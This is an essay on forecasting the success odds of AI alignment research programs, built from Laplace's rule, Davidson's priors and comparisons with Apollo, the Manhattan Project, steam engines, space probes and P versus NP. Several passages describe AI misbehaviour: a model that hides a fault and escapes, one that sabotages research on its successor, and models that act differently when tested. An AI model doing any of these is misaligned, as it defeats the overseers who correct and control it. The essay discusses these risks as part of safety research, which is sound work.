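Two of the four programs have ended, and none has achieved its original goal. Safeguarded AI had secure funding and its mathematics had not been refuted, but the world it was designed for had changed. It therefore belongs neither with the ideas that failed nor with the programs that lost staff, money or priority. Unlike Apollo's engineers, for whom the Moon was no harder to reach in 1969 than in 1961, alignment researchers have to make methods work on systems that keep changing during the research, and a good plan can be out of date within two years.

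The stated reasons are also not fully reliable. Organizations seldom announce that one of their ideas has failed, as MIRI did in 2020. ARIA says it canceled part of Safeguarded AI "as part of a strategic pivot", which would be true whether or not the research had been going well. A coder who relies on such announcements will probably count too few failed ideas and too many changes of priority.

The evidence shows that alignment programs often end, merge or change their goals within a few years, many without any public explanation. It is not enough to estimate a reliable success rate. The four cases were chosen because they are well known, and two of them had 2027 deadlines that have not yet passed. Most of the programs in the surveys are younger than the smallpox campaign was when it succeeded.

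The cases are also not independent. Unexpectedly fast progress in AI changed the plans of both MIRI and ARIA. Researchers move between programs, as Leike did, and as Hubinger did when he went from MIRI to Anthropic. The 2024 review lists Open Philanthropy as a funder of many agendas, so if it changed its mind, several programs could end at once. Ten alignment programs that fail for the same reason provide much less information than ten drugs that fail independently.

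### Whether partial results count

A fair objection to counting zero successes is that the field has made visible progress. Training from human feedback grew partly out of alignment research and is now standard at AI companies. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has found that basic methods for overseeing models work better than expected. Hubinger values "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately produce misaligned behavior, because researchers can test remedies on them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment has turned out easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. On this view, alignment will come from many partial results, and a count that ignores them misses most of what the programs achieved.

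Some of the progress on alignment came from outside alignment programs. In 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could learn human values. Language models now have a good grasp of those values, largely because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. This is encouraging for the alignment problem, but it should not raise estimates of how often alignment programs succeed.

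Partial results also may not last. Leike told Transformer earlier in 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, and Greenblatt expected many methods to stop working once they were. Since then, AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so oversight methods may soon have to work on superhuman models.

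Counting partial results as successes changes what the success rate measures. Each of the four programs produced something useful: an experiment on supervising stronger models, a theorem about uncertainty, a way of finding concepts inside a network, and a set of unfinished mathematical tools. Their success rate is 0% if success means reaching the original goal and 100% if it means producing a useful result. The second figure may help a funder who wants steady progress and doesn't mind where it leads, but it doesn't help estimate the odds that a moonshot will solve alignment. Comparing it with success rates in other fields would require judging their programs by the same loose standard.

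## Turning a count of past programs into a probability

Two past programs are too few for their raw success rate to serve as a prior. MIRI's mathematical program and OpenAI's Superalignment team both ended without solving alignment. A forecaster who used their success rate as a prior would give the next program no chance, and even excellent results could never raise that estimate. Apollo and the Manhattan Project both succeeded, which gives a prior of 100% that bad results could never lower.

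### Laplace's rule of succession

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's answer, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next case succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

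With only Apollo and the Manhattan Project counted, the rule gives 3/4, or 75%. If someone then finds ten forgotten programs that failed, it gives 3/14, or 21%. The new program's prior falls by a factor of 3.5, though the program itself hasn't changed.

The rule softens extreme estimates, but it treats the cases as a random draw and so does nothing about survivorship bias.

Laplace's rule also gives a strange answer for alignment. Two ended programs and no successes give an estimate of 1/4, or 25%, which is higher than the 21% for a sample that includes two famous successes. With so few cases, most of the answer comes from an assumption built into the rule.

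That assumption is that, before any data come in, every success rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Statisticians describe such starting beliefs with beta distributions, a family of curves for an unknown proportion. A Beta(a, b) prior works like an earlier record of a successes and b failures. Its average is a/(a + b), and new cases are simply added to the two counts:

(a + s) / (a + b + n)

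Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. Chapter 4 of *Bayes Rules!*, "Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses", shows that the result is a weighted average of the prior's average and the success rate in the sample. The prior gets a weight of (a + b)/(a + b + n) and the data get the rest. Under Laplace's rule, the initial 50% gets half the weight when there are two cases, but only an eighth when there are 14, as in the tally of presidents' technology goals.

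The textbook gives an example of how slowly data can change a strong prior. Several analysts begin with a Beta(14, 1) prior, which means they expect about 93% of films to have two women who talk to each other about something besides a man. One analyst checks 13 films and another checks 99, and about 46% pass in both samples. The first ends with an estimate of 71% and the second with 53%. An enthusiast for moonshots who started with a similar prior and looked up 13 past programs would also stay too optimistic.

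For moonshots, an initial 50% is hard to defend. The table compares it with two lower starting points.

| Starting belief | Apollo and Manhattan (2 of 2) | With ten failures added (2 of 12) | Ended alignment programs (0 of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, or Beta(1, 1) | 75% | 21% | 25% |
| 10%, or Beta(1, 9) | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 1%, or Beta(1, 99) | 3% | 3% | 1% |

The estimates in the last column differ by a factor of about 25, although all three forecasters saw the same two programs. Someone who starts at 1% is acting as if they had already seen a hundred cases, so two more change their estimate only slightly.

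A forecaster can derive a and b from a larger sample, scaled down, instead of inventing them. Four of the 14 presidential goals succeeded. Someone who thinks each goal is worth a quarter as much evidence as an alignment program would use a = 1 and b = 2.5, which gives an average of 29%. Adding the two ended alignment programs lowers this to 18%. The weight of a quarter is a judgment, but other people can see it and dispute it.

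### Adding a deadline

None of these figures includes a date, but alignment moonshots have a deadline. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. If he is right, a program that succeeds in 2040 may come too late to help.

The simplest way to include time is to assume a constant rate, as in Bergal's curve for conjectures. With the half-life rounded to 100 years, the chance of success is about 7% in ten years and 2% in three.

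Since the recent surge in AI mathematics, the assumption of a constant rate no longer holds, even for the most famous problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven famous problems, and six were still open at the start of 2026. Bergal's curve implies that each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. At that rate, the chance that two or more of the six would be solved in the same year was roughly 1 in 2,000, but at least two were. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Navier–Stokes result improved on one that OpenAI had released in September. The institute chose its list 26 years earlier, so the result cannot be explained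 by picking the problems with hindsight.

Another weakness of a fixed half-life is that it treats the rate as known, so a century of failure would not lower the estimated chance of success in the next year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) presents a method that lowers the estimate as failures accumulate. Davidson developed it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. The forecast deliberately ignored what AI systems could do and has long been out of date, but the method works for any ambitious research goal.

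Davidson treats each year of sustained effort as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule would then have given AI researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, an office tower in London, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

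Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year, from experience with similar goals. Call it 1/X. Davidson also has to choose how many imaginary successes the prior contains, and usually picks one, which makes it a Beta(1, X − 1) prior. After m failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(X + m). The chance that the first n years all fail is

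(X − 1)/X × X/(X + 1) × … × (X + n − 2)/(X + n − 1)

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, which leaves (X − 1)/(X + n − 1). The chance of at least one success within n years is therefore

n / (n + X − 1)

| First-trial probability | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 75% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 1/50 | 6% | 17% | 38% | 67% |
| 1/100 | 3% | 9% | 23% | 50% |
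| 1/300 | 1% | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 9% |

The length of a trial now hardly matters. A forecaster who counts in months instead of years would choose a value of X about twelve times as large and get nearly the same result for ten years.

Past failures greatly reduce the estimated chance of success only if the first-trial probability was high. Suppose serious work on alignment began in 2014, when MIRI set out its technical agenda, and has gone 12 years without success. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/121, or 8%, compared with 9% at the outset. Under Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, the chance falls from 91% to 43%, which is still implausibly high.

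The number of imaginary successes controls how fast the estimate falls. If it starts at 1/100, fifty years of failure lower it to 1/150 with one imaginary success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the last two changes unreasonable and favored values between a half and one. Within that range, the choice makes little difference when the starting estimate is 1/300 or lower.

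A goal may also be impossible, and Davidson gave that a probability of 10% to 20%. Alignment may be impossible too, at least in the strong form that some moonshots aim for. If a forecaster in 2014 put the chance of that at 20% and otherwise used a first-trial probability of 1/100, the 12 years of failure would raise the chance only to 22%. With Laplace's rule, it would rise to 76%. A forecaster who starts out too optimistic can therefore become very pessimistic after a few years of failure.

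### How Davidson chose the first-trial probability

Everything now depends on X, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
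| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The second class is a check on overconfidence. If the method gave high odds to every large project under way in 2020, it would predict implausibly many breakthroughs in the following decade.

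Davidson favored odds of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and thought anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to justify. Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Davidson notes that the reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would have given much lower odds.

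The class that Davidson relied on most shows survivorship bias in a pure form. A supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists scientific and technical achievements such as the periodic table, antibiotics, the atomic bomb and the progress from the first powered flight to the Moon. They took 78 years on average. Davidson acknowledges choosing these examples because they turned out to be successes and leaving out many failed efforts, and says that data on how often ambitious fields succeed would have been ideal. To allow for this, Davidson divides the first-trial probability by three. The main report lists how often research fields achieve their central aims as a topic for future work.

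The factor of three is a guess. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, the odds needed dividing by 18.

The supplement gives two reasons to think that the bias is smaller than it looks. Most experts regarded AGI as feasible in principle, and a year counts as a trial only if researchers keep up a serious effort, which they would be unlikely to do for a hopeless goal. For a single alignment program, though, the second reason also means that the trials stop when the program ends. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, and a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 9% chance of success in ten years only if the program lasts that long.

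Samples that include failures can replace some of this guesswork. If a share r of cases succeeded within T years, the matching value is X = T(1 − r)/r + 1. About 7.9% of drugs entering human trials win approval, and those that do take about ten years, so X is about 118. For the presidents' goals, 4 successes in 14 over roughly a decade give an X of 26. The second figure is more optimistic than any value Davidson thought justifiable, probably because presidents tend to announce goals that already look within reach. Both figures are rough, because the deadlines of the presidential goals ranged from a few years to thirty and neither sample consists of whole research fields.

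It is easy to confuse the yearly chance of success with the total chance over several years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% was the chance of AGI by 2036 that followed from a first-trial probability of 1/300. Someone who used 4% as the first-trial probability would get a ten-year chance of 29% instead of 3%.

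The formula is least reliable for short deadlines, because it gives the first year of work the best odds. Real projects usually have to finish several steps in order. When Davidson modeled such sequences, the chance of success was much lower than the formula's estimate in the early years and came within a factor of two of it only after a few decades. The odds also fall when a project needs several breakthroughs at once. If an alignment agenda needs two independent breakthroughs and each has a 17% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of getting both is 3%.

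### From the field to one program

Davidson's figures and the rates for conjectures are for goals that anyone in a field may reach, so a funder has to convert them into odds for one program. Suppose that

- the field has a 20% chance of ever solving alignment,
- if it does, there is a 5% chance that this program is the one that solves it, and
- if this program does solve it, there is a 50% chance that it does so in time.

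Multiplying the three gives 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The 5% is the average share if 20 programs are competing and exactly one of them will provide the solution. A program that looks far stronger than its rivals might deserve 30%, which would raise the result to 3%.

Skipping the second step produces implausibly high odds. If each of 20 independent programs had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99%. Few people who work on alignment are that confident about the whole field. Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The average program's odds must be well below that.

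The idea of "the one that solves it" is a simplification. A solution may combine the work of five programs, and five funders could then each claim a share of the credit. A program that finds a solution a month before a rival has also added little, even though it succeeded.

Davidson's formula also provides a check on the 50% chance of being in time. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a field has a 20% chance of success within 75 years and a 10% chance within 33, so a 50% chance of being in time corresponds to a deadline about 33 years away. If the deadline is three years away, the field's chance is only 1%, and one program in twenty has a chance of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Patel reports an even shorter forecast from Christiano, who sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

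However, calendar years may be the wrong measure if AI speeds up alignment research as it has sped up mathematics. One alternative is to count person-years. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial, which allows for diminishing returns and roughly doubled the estimate for AGI. Suppose AI systems made the total amount of alignment research ten times larger within three years. If research normally grows by 4% a year, about the long-run American average, that increase would equal 59 ordinary years of growth. The field's chance would rise from 1% to 16%, and the chance for one program in twenty from 0.05% to 0.8%. Christiano hopes for something like this, with AI systems finding the solution themselves as their abilities grow. The calculation assumes that their research would be as useful as human research, and that people could tell whether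 it was.

### Why the priors differ so much

A forecaster could find a source for any of the following figures and quote it as the prior for the same new program.

| Basis | What has to happen | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four well-known alignment programs, all of which produced something useful | The program produces something useful | None | 83% |
| Apollo and the Manhattan Project | The program reaches its goal | None | 75% |
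| Presidents' technology goals, 4 of 14 | The country meets the goal as planned | As announced | 31% |
| Apollo, the Manhattan Project and ten failures | The program reaches its goal | None | 21% |
| Davidson's method, 1/50 | Anyone in the field succeeds | 10 years | 17% |
| Conjectures with a 100-year half-life | Anyone solves the problem | 10 years | 7% |
| Davidson's method, 1/300 | Anyone in the field succeeds | 10 years | 3% |
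| Davidson's method, 1/1,000 | Anyone in the field succeeds | 10 years | 1% |
| 20% × 5% × 50% | This program solves alignment | In time | 0.5% |
| Davidson's method, 1/300, for one program in twenty | This program solves alignment | 3 years | 0.05% |

The first four rows use Laplace's rule. The highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest, though much of the gap exists because the rows estimate different things. Estimates of danger from AI can vary just as widely. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that different ways of using reference classes gave priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070.

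The estimate falls from 75% to 0.5% in three steps. Adding the ten forgotten failures divides it by 3.5, which brings it close to the 20% assumed for the field. Moving from the field to one of its twenty programs divides it by 20, and requiring success in time halves it. Together these steps divide it by 140. On a log scale, the change of unit accounts for more than half of the fall, and adding the forgotten failures for about a quarter. With a three-year deadline, timing would lower the estimate as much as the change of unit does.

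How success is defined can matter more than all of this. A funder who wants any useful result can start from 83%, or somewhat less, since those four programs are well known partly because they produced something. The funder doesn't need to divide that figure by 20, because all 20 programs can produce useful results, whereas only one can be first to solve the problem. Two people who agree about a program's prospects may therefore give it odds of 80% and 0.5% because they define success differently.

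## Steam engines, the atomic bomb, Apollo and P versus NP as comparisons for alignment

People often describe how hard alignment is by comparing it with a famous achievement instead of calculating the odds. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared graph that does this. Its axis marks five increasing levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question, open since 1971, of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The graph shows several views about aligning superintelligent AI, each spread over part of the axis, with one labeled "Anthropic".

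Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the company, used the graph in November 2025 to explain why he was still worried, even though he thought current models were quite well aligned. He wrote that alignment would be no harder than the steam engine if developers only had to train away bad behavior they could easily detect. But he considered Apollo-level difficulty very possible, because the hardest problems had not yet come up. People could still read a record of what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable. They could mostly detect misaligned models by reading the bad reasoning those models wrote down. Developers had also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which reward a model for gathering money and influence. Hubinger doubted that alignment was as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could come close.

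One reader replied that alignment was probably much harder than P versus NP. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current strategies are good enough, would presumably put it near the easy end of the scale. So people who know the same research disagree across almost the whole scale.

### Counting person-years

In 2026 an alignment researcher tried to quantify Olah's scale by asking AI models how many person-years of work each achievement had taken. Anthropic's Claude estimated the historical efforts, and both Claude and ChatGPT estimated the work on alignment.

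| Effort | Person-years | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years, to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years, to 1972 |
| P versus NP, including work still to come | 6,000–60,000 | 55 years so far |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

These estimates are loose guesses, and some are inconsistent. The steam estimate includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for boiler inspectors, but Claude's note for that entry gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, or 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. The range for alignment is wide because the models' estimates differed. One ChatGPT estimate of 12,000 to 26,000 person-years did not overlap with either of two comparable estimates from Claude, and the researcher never found a clear reason why. For P versus NP, Claude estimated only the work done so far, at 3,000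 to 6,000 person-years. The researcher scaled this up with an openly arbitrary guess, which works out to the job being 10% to 50% finished.

The rows also count different things. The steam estimate covers only people who worked mainly on safety, not everyone who built engines. The Apollo estimate covers all of the rocketry that led to the Moon landings, because safety was hard to separate from the rest. Counting alignment the way Apollo is counted would add the people who build AI systems and make the last row far larger.

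The researcher then compared how far each field had got after the same amount of work. Steam safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870. By then engineers had safety valves and regular boiler inspections, but 75% to 88% of the work was still ahead of them. By 27,000 person-years they had finished or nearly finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years around 1945, when German V-2 missiles were hitting London, and 27,000 around 1954, four years before NASA began. The researcher thought alignment looked less complete than steam safety at the same point and further along than rocketry in 1954, so it is probably between the two in difficulty. The researcher guessed that alignment was 10% to 20% done. If it has taken about 10,000 person-years so far, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000.

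However, the amount of work a field has done is a poor guide to how much remains. NASA's own programs account for about 97% of the Apollo estimate, and nobody had started them in 1954, so a forecaster that year would have had to guess the size of nearly the whole job.

The estimates show that Olah's scale measures more than effort. By person-years alone, P versus NP would sit next to the steam engine, at roughly a hundredth of Apollo's total. It comes after Apollo on the scale because it needs a new idea, which extra money and staff may not produce. The researcher thought alignment would belong with P versus NP only if most current work is useless for controlling superintelligence and the solution depends on some abstract advance that few people, or none, are pursuing. The researcher thought neither was likely, since safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another. But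 boiler safety also needed thermodynamics, and aviation safety needed aerodynamics, so precautions alone will not be enough if alignment is missing a science of that kind.

### One try or many

These projects also differ in how often their builders could fail and try again. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that even if alignment is that easy, people could still die from getting it wrong. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 but eventually gave up on fixing its problems, leaving later inventors to make the design practical. In 1769, after four years' work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot finished a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which pumps had never needed, and he allegedly drove it into a wall.

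Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765 if any mistake would kill them. An AI company could be in a similar position if it aligns one model, then builds a much more powerful one on which the same methods fail. A little tinkering would fix the fault, but the new model hides it and escapes before anyone can do so. A company in a race might also skip alignment work it knew how to do. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10% even if alignment is easy and methods that work on weaker models carry over to superintelligence.

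Some readers objected that this misreads the graph. One thought a charitable reading of Olah's scale already counts the lack of second chances as part of a problem's difficulty, so a problem that allows only one try is harder than the steam engine by definition. Another took the axis to mean total effort, roughly in person-hours, however people spend them. Both readings are reasonable, but they put the same problem at different points on the scale.

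Repeated tries can make success likely even when each try will probably fail. If each design has a 20% chance of working, engineers who get ten independent tries have an 89% chance that at least one works, compared with 20% for a single try.

A place on the scale is therefore not a probability. To get one, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly people will do the work and when they have to finish. A field that supplies R person-years in its first year and grows at a rate g will complete this much in t years:

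R × ((1 + g)^t − 1) / g

Suppose alignment researchers supply 2,000 person-years this year and the field grows by 25% a year. They will finish in about 8 years if 40,000 person-years of work remain, and in about 11 if 90,000 remain. An Apollo-sized 3.5 million would take about 27 years. The largest job is almost 90 times the size of the smallest but takes only about three and a half times as long, because the field keeps growing. None of the three would meet a deadline three years away, but all would meet one thirty years away, provided that more people mean more progress. With either deadline, the date matters more than whether alignment is closer to the steam engine or to Apollo.

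### Space probes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare alignment with projects that engineers have to get right the first time. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they name several "curses" that have befallen such projects, including space probes and nuclear reactors, according to Adler's review. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) examines two probes in detail.

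NASA's Viking 1 lander had been operating on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had foreseen that it might need remote fixes, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which left the engineers unable to send a correction, and they never regained contact.

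The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators thought fuel and oxidizer vapors had probably leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months in space on the ground. Yudkowsky points out that the spacecraft's engineers knew the relevant physics essentially exactly, whereas nobody understands the inner workings of a language model nearly as well. Any test of an AI system too weak to take over also differs crucially from the real situation, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

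As evidence about the odds, the two probes are a hand-picked sample of failures, biased in the opposite direction from a sample of only Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Viking 1 is a strange choice for a list of failures, since it landed safely and worked for years. Successful first tries are just as easy to list. Apollo 11 reached the Moon's surface on the program's first attempt at a landing, and the United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Estimating a success rate for first tries would require a list of all of them. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on such a rate. He accepts that most probes succeed, but argues that if careful engineers with an exact theory still lose some of them, people without a theory will do much worse.

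Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2023, when SpaceX's first Starship rocket exploded on its test launch. He wrote that anyone who couldn't land such a rocket on the first try was not qualified to run an AGI company, and that no other human was either. A commenter on *the rocket alignment problem part 2* replied that he was confusing "can't retry if you fail" with "no opportunity to experiment". SpaceX let its rocket fail because failure was cheap. The commenter thought it more useful to ask how much more it would have cost to succeed the first time if the engineers could run as many smaller tests as they wanted. An extra 10% would be manageable, and double the cost would be a problem but not close to doom. Ten times the cost would be a hard political problem, because somebody would have to persuade companies or governments to pay it. Another reader thought the cost would be at least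 that high, since cutting the risk of failure from 10% to 1% could easily take ten times the money and time.

Yudkowsky agrees that people can learn from weaker AI systems, so the dispute is about how much. In one reply to his 2026 essay, each new level of AI capability carries some risk of an irreversible catastrophe, and research on the previous levels can lower that risk. Suppose there are five levels, each with a 10% risk. The chance of surviving all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. If earlier research halves the risk at every level, the chance rises to 77%. If it halves the risk at the first four levels but the fifth is so different that the risk there is 50%, the chance falls to 41%.

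Critics and supporters of the space-probe comparison mostly disagree about that last step. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, argues that a model trained with today's methods could plausibly keep following instructions even after it gains far more freedom to act. In his answer to Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger gave a reason to expect trouble even before a misaligned model is able to take over the world. Developers will probably use the model to help design its successor, and it could sabotage that research so that the successor shares its goals instead of the developers'. The last chance to correct a mistake could then pass unnoticed.

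NASA's engineers lost some space probes because space differed from their test chambers, but nobody can infer from those losses how much a superintelligence will differ from the models that came before it.

### What the Manhattan Project had to work with

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of solving a hard problem quickly with money and talent. Martin and Halina (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, call it a myth that the project was a triumph of nuclear physics. When the project began in 1942, it could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear research. Physicists had discovered the neutron in 1932 and worked out the principles of fission by the end of that decade. The main remaining questions were how to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, how to make enough plutonium, and how to detonate it. These questions were very difficult,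 but everyone knew what an answer would look like.

Martin and Halina add that the flight of refugees from Europe had left the United States with an unusual number of the world's leading physicists, and that the war allowed the government to put them all to work on one goal. They also mention the money spent, about $30 billion at today's prices, and the fear that Germany would build the bomb first. They were arguing against a crash program to build artificial general intelligence, which they doubted would succeed while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Part of their case has aged badly, because AI has since advanced enormously without that understanding and leading AI companies have raised more money than the bomb cost. The objection is stronger for alignment. A company can sell a model without understanding why it works, but it is hard to be confident that a model will stay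 safe in new conditions without knowing why it is safe now.

A commenter on van Merwijk's *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022) reduces the bomb project to a single division:

time to a bomb = critical mass of uranium-235 / rate of separating it

According to a forum comment, early estimates of the critical mass, the amount needed for an explosion, varied by a factor of ten, so a bomb might have taken anywhere from one year to ten. Once experiments had narrowed the range, one known method of separating uranium isotopes would have produced a bomb in about three years. Plutonium was a gamble to save time. The comment is not a historian's account, but it fits Jogalekar's view that the theory was essentially complete by the summer of 1942. Nobody can make a similar calculation for alignment, because nobody knows which two or three quantities to measure.

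Whether the Manhattan Project counts as a success depends on which deadline a forecaster chooses. The same commenter counts it as a failure because its scientists wanted a bomb before the war in Europe ended, and Germany surrendered two months before the first test. Van Merwijk replied that a better standard for a comparison with AI is whether the United States built a bomb before an enemy did. The project easily met that standard.

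In 2022, van Merwijk thought it plausible that the world would one day start a Manhattan Project for alignment, with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, but he doubted that it would work. He thought that forty of the best AI scientists with unlimited money would probably not solve the problem within a few years, because they would have no agreed plan for dividing the work. If he is right, early theoretical work makes a later crash program more likely to succeed, and a funder should judge that work partly by whether it produces such a plan.

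### Whether alignment is a problem of that kind

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung object to the idea of "solving" alignment the way physicists built the bomb. They argue that five common assumptions about alignment may each be false. The bomb project fits all five quite well. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Assumption | The atomic bomb | Alignment |
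|---|---|---|
| It is binary, either solved or unsolved | A bomb explodes or it doesn't | A model can behave well in some situations and badly in others |
| It is a natural kind, a category that exists whatever people call it | Fission works the same way whatever people believe | People may have to decide what counts as aligned |
| It is mainly a technical and scientific problem | Building a bomb was mostly engineering | Someone has to choose whose intentions an AI system follows |
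| It is realistically achievable | Physicists had good reasons to think so by 1942 | Nobody knows |
| It has a clear test | The explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 | A model may behave differently when it detects a test |

The third assumption is doubtful even for the bomb. Martin and Halina recount that a group of physicists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the weapon in the war. The physicists foresaw an arms race, but the government ignored them. The project solved its technical problem, but its scientists had no control over the result.

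Friederich and Dung warn that this framing may encourage faster AI development than is responsible. A government that believes a crash program can solve alignment on schedule has less reason to slow down. The framing also affects the starting odds. A forecaster who treats alignment as a single yes-or-no problem can look up how often similar projects succeed. Without that assumption, the forecaster has to say how well aligned an AI system must be, and in which situations, before a success rate means anything.

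Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined, because human values are not stable enough to serve as a target, and that any version precise enough to test can't be solved. Where alignment does seem solvable, a solution might not prevent much harm, since many of the dangers come from large numbers of people and AI systems interacting. He concludes that AI safety is a permanent task. If so, Apollo and the bomb are the wrong kind of comparison, and a better one would be aviation safety, where the question is how often things go wrong each year. Martin and Halina similarly compare AI in general to the electrical grid, which private companies built piece by piece and which needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

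These objections don't rule out alignment moonshots. A program can still aim at something narrower, such as a method for detecting when a model is lying, and forecasters can estimate its chance of success. But success would not necessarily mean that alignment as a whole had been solved.

### P versus NP and research done by AI

A proof would settle P versus NP whichever way the answer came out, whereas a proof that alignment was impossible would be valuable mainly as a reason to stop building more powerful AI. Until recently, P versus NP also seemed a safe example of a problem that nobody would solve soon. Mathematicians had made progress largely by showing that three kinds of argument could not work, and the founder of one remaining approach had guessed that it might take a century.

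In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle that involves finding values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

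The new algorithms are still too slow to count as easy in the technical sense, so they leave P versus NP open. The problem was still unsolved on December 3, according to *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026), an article on a related algebraic problem. Specialists disagree about how close a proof is. In a blog post of November 25, 2026, about that week's AI results, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P and NP are different but sees no good approach to a proof. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), he stood by an old prediction that "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

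Someone who said in 2023 that alignment was as hard as P versus NP meant that it might take generations. If Aaronson is right, "as hard as P versus NP" could soon describe a problem that AI solves within a few years. The order of Olah's scale might even reverse, because Apollo needed factories, test stands and hundreds of thousands of workers, and AI can't yet replace most of those as quickly as it can search for a proof. The mathematical parts of alignment could then take less time than the experiments on large models and the work of getting many companies to adopt the results.

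Person-years have the same problem. They are a reasonable measure of difficulty only while people do nearly all the work. Claude's estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 person-years for P versus NP measures the work people have done on it. If an AI system settles the question next year, that total will hardly change, and P versus NP will appear to have been easier than making boilers safe.

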